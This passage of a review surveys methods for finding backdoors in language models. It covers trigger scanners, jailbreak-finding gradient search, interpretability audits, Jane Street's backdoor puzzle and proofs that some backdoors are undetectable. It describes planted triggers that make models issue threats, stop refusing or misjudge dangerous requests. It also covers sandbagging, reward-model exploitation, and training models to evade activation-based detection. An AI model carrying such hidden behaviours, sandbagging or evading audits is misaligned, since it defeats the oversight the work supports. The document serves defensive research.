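BAIT uses about 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For Llama 2, it tries 32,000 starting tokens instead of $32{,}000^7$ possible seven-token outputs. If one starting token leads to the same continuation with high probability after many unrelated prompts, that continuation is probably the hidden output. BAIT flags a model if the continuation's average probability is above 0.9.

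One of the test models had learned to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 26% and "have" 17%. A simple search would have chosen "are" and produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. BAIT instead looks one token further ahead when several tokens are plausible. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 99%, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 17%, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the threat.

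In the main comparison, on 122 open-weight models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while five gradient-based methods averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can check some hosted models. Shen and colleagues put backdoors into three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. BAIT's running time grows with the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights but 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, whose vocabulary is eight times as large. The method also assumes that the backdoor has one fixed output. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider searches for consistent wording ineffective for models that generate code. The same security flaw can be written in many ways.

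*ICLScan* needs only the model's answers. The tester writes a prompt with several example exchanges, some of which show a made-up trigger followed by harmful output. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the made-up trigger from these examples more easily than clean models do, so the tester flags the model if the trigger works more often than a set threshold. The paper reports near-perfect detection.

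Neither method did as well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own fixed-output models:

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often selected a phrase that scored higher than the true output. It then needed a second language model to judge whether any of the phrases it found were suspicious. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact hidden output, which a real auditor would not have.

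Each of the three methods looked best in its own developers' tests, so a comparison run by one of those developers isn't enough to establish which is best. The comparison does show that near-perfect results on one collection of backdoors may not carry over to another.

### ToxScreen's larger test

In July, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presented a much more varied collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, based on six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, answer in a strongly negative tone, label dangerous requests as safe, or speak badly of one particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year being 2027, any of several names for Joe Biden, a request written in Gen-Z slang, and a person who comes up in the conversation.

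Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about. The defender has no training data, clean reference model or information about the trigger, and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

It is reasonable to assume that the defender knows the behaviour, because a search without that knowledge would also flag ordinary instructions. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that the phrase "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. Mechanically, this is a trigger, and every capable model has countless others like it. A scanner that flagged any phrase with a strong effect would flag them all, so somebody has to specify which effects are unacceptable.

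### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

Three of the methods in ToxScreen use gradients to look for a short string that causes the behaviour. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a string of five tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Instead they found generic *jailbreaks*, strings that get a model to ignore its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

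The search gives a high score to any string that makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. Many strings can do this, and the score doesn't favour the one the attacker chose, so the gradient leads to whichever working string is easiest to reach. A successful search therefore shows that the model can produce the behaviour, which is true of most models, but not that anyone has tampered with it.

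### What the token look-up can show

A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In some of the others, the model had barely learned the backdoor during training, so there was little to detect.

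Even a first-place ranking could be meaningless. In one backdoored Qwen3-4B model, trained to label dangerous requests as safe after the trigger, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect. In another Qwen3-4B model, trained to stop refusing, the planted trigger ranked 345th, so an auditor who checked only the top of the list would have missed it.

The researchers themselves put the trigger on the list of candidates, and they inserted each candidate where the model had learned to expect the trigger. A real defender could do neither. If a model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has only a 16% chance of including a particular one-token trigger. Testing the entire vocabulary with 150 prompts per token would take about 22.5 million runs, which is a lot of compute but possible. Testing every two-token trigger the same way would take more than 3 trillion runs.

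So the look-up shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger once it is on a list of candidates, but it does not show how to build a list that includes the trigger. Microsoft's leakage step might supply that list, since it produces candidates without anyone knowing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues did not test the two together, and Microsoft's scanner is not among the four methods they compared.

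### Separating triggers from lookalikes

Even with a good list, the defender has to distinguish a planted trigger from strings that have the same effect for ordinary reasons. Hughes and colleagues tried a filter based on how the model's weights take part in a refusal. They calculate a number, $\sigma_1$, that is large when small changes to the input strongly affect how the refusal depends on the weights. They then compare its value with and without a candidate $c$:

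$$
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without } c)}.
$$

A planted trigger seems to bypass the normal refusal mechanism, which makes $\sigma_1$ drop. Generic jailbreaks mostly reduced $\sigma_1$ less. Accepting only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or below removed most of the lookalikes and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper's method description gives a threshold of 0.70, so researchers still need to test the filter with a threshold set in advance.

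Li and colleagues had a similar problem with models that classify text. They fine-tuned a small model to judge film reviews, with "Tell me seriously." as a trigger for a positive verdict. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each pushed the model towards "positive", "seriously" came 830th, behind naturally positive words such as "Effective" and "proficient". They added a penalty for any token that changed the model's internal state in the same direction as a normal positive review does. This raised "seriously" to second place and moved "Effective" from first to 2,354th.

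A better ranking also makes longer triggers easier to find. The search can keep the most promising single tokens and add one token at a time, so it doesn't try every three-token combination. This works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the approach on backdoors that make answers longer, in models with up to 12 billion weights. With the penalty, the search recovered the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously" in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and the texts. A comparison method recovered it in 7 to 19 runs.

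### What no method found

Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably reveals every backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes the same, but appears to describe an earlier version of their study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

They suggest two weaker warning signs. The first is that almost any random string can jailbreak the model. They consider this suspicious in itself, although careless training might also cause it. The second is a change in the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the score and those that changed the tone raised it, by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other standard tests hardly changed. But the researchers measured these changes against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which they assume the defender doesn't have.

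### Why topics and situations are harder than fixed strings

The methods that recover a trigger all search for a string of tokens, but a trigger can also be a subject, a tone or a set of circumstances. The poisoned training examples may express such a trigger in hundreds of different wordings with no phrase in common. In that case, motif discovery can't find the trigger, even if the model leaks some of those examples.

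The scoring step also becomes less useful when the trigger is the subject of the request. Microsoft's scanner puts a candidate trigger in front of a prompt and measures how the two interact, which assumes that they are separate pieces of text. If the trigger is the subject, the tester can't remove it and still ask the same question.

ToxScreen includes a backdoor that makes models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. The attack succeeded 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the base model. The poisoned prompts contained no special word, and Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection. A token search cannot find it unless the defender already suspects that Musk is the trigger.

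In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested in September whether a model with a topic-based trigger leaks its poisoned data. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They then let the model generate 512 texts without a prompt and had another language model check each one for a connection to the trigger.

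Only one of the 512 texts was related to the trigger, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire". It would not have activated the backdoor, because it shows no sign of obsession with Harry Potter. A scanner that looks for recurring patterns would also discard it, because it is the only such text. The researchers' own detection method, covered in the next section, however, ranked it second.

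Besides using a different kind of trigger, the test included it in only about 5% of the training examples, compared with half in Microsoft's experiment. Haselhorst and colleagues also used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. The lower share of poisoned examples probably isn't the whole explanation, since 5% of 512 would still be about 26 texts. But the test covers only one backdoor in one model, and a fairer comparison would give a fixed phrase and a topic the same share of the training data.

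Topic-based triggers can also respond to related subjects, which sometimes helps the defender. ToxScreen's Joe Biden trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" in Llama 3.1 8B, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who happened to test another well-known politician would have discovered the behaviour. The Harry Potter backdoor was more precise, probably because its training data included similar prompts with normal answers. ToxScreen's clean examples were the same requests without the trigger, so the model was not trained to distinguish one politician from another.

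Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use or being tested. ToxScreen contains no such triggers. To find them, or triggers that are ordinary topics, a defender has to guess which circumstances matter and recreate them.

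## Investigating a model with interpretability tools and auditors

Guessing what might activate a backdoor is hard to do with a fixed scan. In an *audit*, people or AI agents form a suspicion about a model, test it, and use the result to decide what to try next. They can use any of the scans described so far, along with *interpretability* tools, which help them work out what the model is computing.

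### What an auditor can see inside a running model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called *activations*. Unlike the model's weights, activations change with every input. Most of the tools in this section read the *residual stream*, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to.

A *linear probe* reduces these numbers to one score. If $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of the same length and $b$ is a constant, then

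$$
\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b.
$$

Researchers work out $w$ from examples, such as activations recorded on honest and on deceptive statements. A high score on a new prompt means that the model's activations resemble those recorded on the deceptive statements. The auditor has to decide in advance what to look for.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require that decision. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary:

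$$
h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j.
$$

Here $d_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is how active the feature is, which is zero for most features. Researchers, usually with help from a language model, label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor can then read a short list of labels, such as "references to gluten and gluten-free diets", instead of thousands of numbers, though some labels are vague or wrong.

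### Probes that warn of misbehaviour

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models with backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Haselhorst and colleagues' summary, the probes used the residual stream to predict when a model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of contrasting statements, so they needed no examples of the backdoor in action.

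Such a probe monitors a model in use and raises an alert only when somebody enters a trigger. It does not find the trigger itself, so it is of little help to an organisation testing a model before adopting it.

Later attempts have been less encouraging. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants in the Jane Street puzzle described below, reports that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The entrants suspect that the method works only if the model has learned a general internal state of "defecting", which many backdoors may not produce. Their test was informal, and the only trigger they are known to have found was for a small practice model.

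The original test models may also have been unusual. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tried to replicate the 2024 study and found that whether a backdoor survived safety training depended on details of the setup, which sometimes had the opposite effect from the original. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that most test backdoors come from cheap fine-tuning, and that people are unlikely to put models attacked so crudely into production. A probe that works on such models may not work on a carefully made backdoor.

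### Features that detect a trigger may not control the behaviour

Switching off an SAE feature that is active only when the trigger is present may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless backdoors. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German.

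The researchers trained SAEs on the models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They looked for features that were active on prompts with the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text. The translation requests were an important control, because a feature that simply represents French would otherwise look like a trigger detector. They scored each feature with

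$$
F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},
$$

where $P$ is the share of the feature's activations that came from triggered prompts and $R$ is the share of triggered prompts that activated it. A score of 1 means that the feature was active on every triggered prompt and on none of the controls.

They then switched the selected features off on triggered prompts, to see whether the model stayed in English. They also switched features on in prompts without a trigger, to see whether it changed language. These are the best results from a middle layer of the larger model:

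| Backdoor and type of SAE | Best $F_1$ | Drop in language switching with features off | Switching without a trigger, with a feature on |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, JumpReLU | 1.000 | 79 percentage points | 89% |
| French, Matryoshka | 1.000 | 6 percentage points | 2% |
| German, JumpReLU | 0.946 | 2 percentage points | 7% |

The best scores in a table row can come from different SAEs of the same type. For the two French rows, the researchers raised the share of triggered examples in the SAEs' training data from about 0.02% to 1%. Even so, both types of SAE produced perfect detectors for French, but only one gave much control over the behaviour.

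Features from the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger reliably, but switching them off rarely stopped the language change. The features that controlled the change were in the residual stream, which carries the signal from the trigger to the output.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads (the units that perform the attention calculation) cut the attack success rate by over 90%. The selection method may explain why this result is stronger than the one for attention features. Yu and colleagues chose heads by their estimated causal effect on the backdoor, while Antoun and colleagues chose features by how well they detected the trigger. The backdoors also differed, since Yu and colleagues studied fine-tuned models and Gaperon learned its triggers in pretraining.

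A vendor that claims to have found and removed "the backdoor feature" should therefore be able to show that the behaviour stopped. Both studies also started with backdoors the researchers could already activate, so the results are better evidence about repairing a known backdoor than about finding an unknown one.

### Working backwards from a known behaviour

The ToxScreen tests assumed that a defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the same assumption in 2025 and used ideas as triggers instead of fixed strings.

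One of their models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of other prompts. Their simplest method starts from the known answer and calculates which SAE features would make that answer more likely if strengthened. The top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. The method worked even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer", so it did not depend on the word "fruit" appearing in the reply.

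They also ran a blind test. Hua built a model that gave a fixed answer when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic-sounding language, and told Qin only the answer. A more elaborate method gave Qin a short list of features. Several were irrelevant, including one for the word "usher", but others concerned astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin wrote prompts combining these ideas and found the trigger.

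The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on invented articles claiming that people with peanut allergies could no longer eat bananas. Starting from the model's warning about bananas, they found features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. The results were similarly poor on an unmodified Llama model. When they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, the simple method ranked a Mars-related feature among the top ten in only one of the three layers they tried.

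Qin, Hua and colleagues accept that fixed replies may have made their artificial backdoors unusually easy to trace. They are no longer pursuing this research.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In September 2026, Haselhorst and colleagues published a method for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour. It requires a suspect model, a public model believed to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The researchers took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

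The auditor fine-tunes the clean model until its activations on these prompts closely match the suspect's. This reference model learns how the suspect handles ordinary requests, but it has no chance to learn a backdoor that the prompts never activate. The auditor then runs both models on a new and broader set of prompts and measures the remaining difference. One version of the score is

$$
s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left( 1 - \cos\!\left( h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x) \right) \right),
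$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}$ are the activations of the two models at layer $\ell$. The score is zero when the activations point in the same direction at every layer. The auditor sorts the prompts by score and reads those at the top.

The public model does not have to be the one the suspect model was made from, so the method can in principle reveal a backdoor in a base model, which subtracting weights cannot do.

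The researchers tested every suspect model with the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking of the groups by how close it came to an ideal ranking, which puts the groups most relevant to the backdoor first and scores 1. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The method also worked on other hidden behaviours, including political censorship, though less clearly in some cases. The same version of the score was 0.30 for Qwen2.5's handling of sensitive political topics, against 0.16 for random rankings.

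The size of the signal varied widely. In the table, a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Federal affiliation plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Overt racism | 10.4 | 0.5 |

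An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to have a near miss in the collection than the trigger itself. Near misses for the last two backdoors were barely distinguishable from ordinary prompts, so finding these backdoors probably requires a prompt that activates them. The collection could plausibly include such a prompt when the trigger is emotional vulnerability, which is common in real conversations, but this is much less likely when the trigger is an arbitrary string.

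The choice of test prompts also helped the method somewhat. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they would expect any large collection to include such prompts. A real auditor can't be sure that their collection will include prompts close to the trigger they are looking for.

An attacker who knew about the method could train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. When the researchers tried this, they could not hide the signal without also weakening the backdoor. The result is promising, but it covers only one kind of evasion.

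### Blind auditing exercises

In a *blind auditing exercise*, one group builds a model with a secret and other groups try to discover the secret. This can show whether investigators use their tools well, which tests of a single tool don't show.

In a 2025 exercise, researchers taught a language model about flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model began doing what it had been taught would score highly with reward models, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated it without knowing its objective or how it had been trained.

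Three teams found the hidden objective. Between them they used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, failed. An adopter of an open-weight model is between these positions, because it has the internals but seldom the training data.

Another exercise concerned *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Extra training could bring out the abilities a sandbagging model was hiding, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore have wrongly flagged some honest models.

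### Jane Street's puzzle

The closest thing to a public audit of a frontier-size model was a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. It released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find the triggers. Entrants could download the full weights or use an online service that returned answers and activations. They also received a practice model with about 7 billion weights, based on Qwen2.5.

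About 100 people entered. Jane Street announced the results on 12 May, and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant, summarises the firm's account:

| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice model | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English | About 15 people |
| Model 1 | A grid of "O" and "." characters | Calculates the next step of the Game of Life | Three people |
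| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nobody |

The Game of Life is a mathematical game in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive.

Some entrants solved the practice model by exaggerating its fine-tuning. They subtracted the weights of the original Qwen model and added the difference back several times over:

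$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha \, \Delta W.
$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the practice model. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, written by an entrant, reports that at about $\alpha = 5$ the model consistently wrote out the golden ratio without any trigger, and at $\alpha = 10$ it produced gibberish. Once the entrant knew the hidden behaviour, they needed only a few guesses about famous numbers to find that the trigger was pi. Jane Street found that general mentions of pi often worked too, because the trigger had spread during training.

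The same entrant spent most of a month studying the large models' answers and activations without success. On the last day, the entrant compared model 1's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and projected the differences onto the vocabulary, as in the static methods described earlier. Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in several early layers. The entrant gave Google's Gemini lists of these tokens and the model's responses to them, and Gemini soon suggested the Game of Life. Claude and a free version of ChatGPT did not find the pattern in similar lists.

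The entrant then checked the idea. Model 1 calculated the next step for a new grid of "O" and "." characters, but not when the grid used "X" instead of "O" or when "Solve this:" came before it. Model 2 only described the grid as a shape. The entrant does not say whether Jane Street counted this as one of the three full solutions.

### Convincing wrong answers

The failed attempts are at least as useful to a prospective auditor. In March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced triggers for all three large models, including the date October 2025 and the name "Edward Earth". The evidence seemed strong. Each model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times but complied when given its supposed trigger, and nearby dates did not work. Another entrant congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

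All three answers were wrong. Kruger now attributes the results to the models' tendency to play along with a role. The weight comparison for model 1 had turned up many "." and "O" tokens, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued "October", which looked more meaningful. Five AI models Kruger had set up to debate the evidence also favoured "October".

Other entrants had similar experiences. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* found that model 1 wrote a less secure password check after "Current year: 2025.", which closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. But "Hello." had the same effect, the year 2026 did not, and the behaviour was unrelated to the real trigger. The two entrants who tested the probes used three different methods on model 3, and all three pointed to the token "REF" and endless repetition. Jane Street did not credit anyone with identifying that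 model's backdoor.

Large language models respond to strange inputs in many strange ways, and an auditor who expects a backdoor will tend to see one. Jane Street's list of common false alarms included jailbreaks, German text from model 3, and models that identified themselves as Claude after someone typed "hello claude". The original DeepSeek model also identifies itself as Claude after that prompt, so testing it would have ruled out that false alarm. Changing one detail of a prompt at a time also eliminated several theories.

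### What a buyer would need

The puzzle's entrants had several advantages that a buyer would normally lack. They knew that every model had a backdoor, so they had reason to keep looking after weeks of finding nothing. They could also identify the original models and download clean copies for comparison. About 100 people worked on it, but they still failed to solve two of the three large models.

The tools also require different things:

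| Approach | Access to the model | What the auditor needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations during use | Contrasting examples of the state to detect |
| SAE | Activations | An SAE trained for that model, and often the trigger or hidden behaviour |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations | A clean model and a broad collection of prompts |
| Comparing or exaggerating weight changes | Full weights | The clean base model |

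An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can get its weights and activations, but may find the other requirements harder to meet. For instance, there may be no SAEs for that model. Antoun and colleagues tried to train SAEs for the Gaperon model with 24 billion weights, but the training did not reliably converge and they did not have the resources for many more attempts. The large puzzle models have 28 times as many weights.

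Just running such a model takes a lot of work. Each of Jane Street's large models takes up about 600 gigabytes. The astrophysicist spent a few hundred euros on computing, mostly on getting things to work, and did not solve models 2 or 3. A large company could afford far more. Skilled investigators are probably harder to find than computing power, and an AI agent can only partly replace them if, like Kruger's panel, it may endorse a wrong answer.

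A buyer also has no list of the triggers to check its findings against. Kruger believed for seven weeks that the puzzle was solved, and learned otherwise only because Jane Street published the triggers.

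## What a clean scan can and cannot establish

Most people who searched Jane Street's large models failed to find the backdoors, although all three models had one. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found any backdoor present. Researchers have proved that no feasible test does better than guessing for some kinds of model. Those proofs do not cover the language models that organisations adopt today. For these models, doubts about a clean scan come mostly from how rare backdoors are and how researchers test their scanners.

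### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company work out how to get any application approved with a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

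They call a backdoor undetectable if every test $D$ that finishes in a feasible time satisfies

$$
\bigl|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean model}) = 1]\bigr| \approx 0,
$$

where 1 means that the test flags the model. These two probabilities are the detection rate and the false positive rate. A test that caught 90% of such backdoors would therefore also flag about 90% of clean models.

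An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that testers cannot detect from the model's answers alone. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the key. Even a tester who reads the weights cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, but may well notice that the model contains a signature check.

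Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it is possible for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. Many of the numbers in these networks are random, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that only look random. For the first kind, telling the difference would mean solving lattice problems, which cryptographers also rely on for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For the second, it would mean solving *sparse PCA*, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements.

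Later work extended the proofs to deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoored network that even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish from an honestly trained one. The network's first layer must be a random matrix that training never changes, and it must compress its input heavily. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs too much. Unusually, the backdoor lets its owner change an input greatly while barely changing the output, which might help a forbidden item pass as a permitted one.

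In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) worked with image classifiers of the kinds used in practice. Their proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard and compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added. An adopter who had the developer's signed original could still tell that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was more than noise. In tests on one standard image dataset, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time. Across all their tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

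Only one of these extensions covers language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that developers *obfuscate* every model before release, meaning they rewrite it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can work out how it produces them. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

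### Why poisoned data cannot hide a rule in the same way

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an outsider who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less power.

Recall that $T(x)$ is the rule that decides whether an input contains the trigger. To install it, the attacker prepares $m$ examples and gives each a normal or harmful answer according to $T$. Ordinary training then produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. But this means that training has learned $T$ from $m$ labelled examples, so a defender with $m$ labelled examples of their own could run the same training and get a working copy, $\hat{T}$. Its error is at most

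$$
\Pr[\hat{T}(x) \neq T(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1),
$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers that fail to activate the backdoor and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs that activate it by accident. The better the backdoor works for the attacker, the better the defender's copy. If a rule is too hard for any feasible training to learn, poisoning cannot install it in the first place.

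Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides did no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not stop the defender's copies from learning the easy one.

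The need for labelled examples limits how useful this method is to an adopter. Kaneko's defender already had inputs known to activate the backdoor, but an organisation vetting a model has none. In another experiment, an older trigger reconstruction method supplied the examples by searching the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the hidden output, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender would not know.

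The result also does not cover a malicious developer who writes a rule directly into the weights. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic rules into transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. According to that work, nobody without the key can bring out the hidden behaviour. If so, trigger reconstruction would fail even if a tester noticed something odd in the weights.

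### Catching a trigger when it arrives

A defender could also leave the model alone and check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no. An attacker chooses a function, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker makes an altered version that answers differently on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original with an ordinary input or the altered version with the trigger, and has to tell which.

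With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of being right is

$$
\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).
$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defence takes small samples of the function's own answers, uses each sample to predict the answer to the new input, and takes a vote among the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender raises an alarm. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will seldom appear in a small sample, so it rarely influences the vote.

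$d$ is enormous for large neural networks, and the exact procedure takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence works for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. That class includes obfuscated programs, so the result does not show that any particular language model cannot be defended. A bigger obstacle to using the theory is that it assumes the trigger is chosen at random, while real attackers choose their own.

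None of the undetectability proofs covers an ordinary language model whose weights the tester can read:

| Result | What it covers | Does it apply to today's language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, answers only | Any classifier | Not directly, though the idea plausibly carries over to hosted models |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full weights | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | No |
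| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Only if developers released them in that form |
| Kaneko | Rules learned only from the labels of poisoned data | Yes, once the defender has examples of the trigger |
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes-or-no functions with a random trigger | Not directly |

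This is limited comfort, since nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary language models are detectable either.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

As with scans for malicious files, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Bulut's study of weight summaries included enough clean models for a worked example. Its method caught 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes (85%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

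Suppose that one fine-tune in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind Bulut tested. Nobody knows the true share, so this is only an illustration. Among a million fine-tunes, 1,000 would be bad, and the scan would flag 851 of them and miss 149. It would also flag 21,853 of the 999,000 clean ones. Therefore

$$
P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{851}{851 + 21{,}853} \approx 4\%, \qquad
P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{149}{149 + 977{,}147} \approx \frac{1}{6{,}600}.
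$$

The value of a flag depends heavily on the starting assumption:

| Share of models that are bad | Chance that a flagged model is bad | Chance that a passed model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 1 in 650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 1 in 6,600 |
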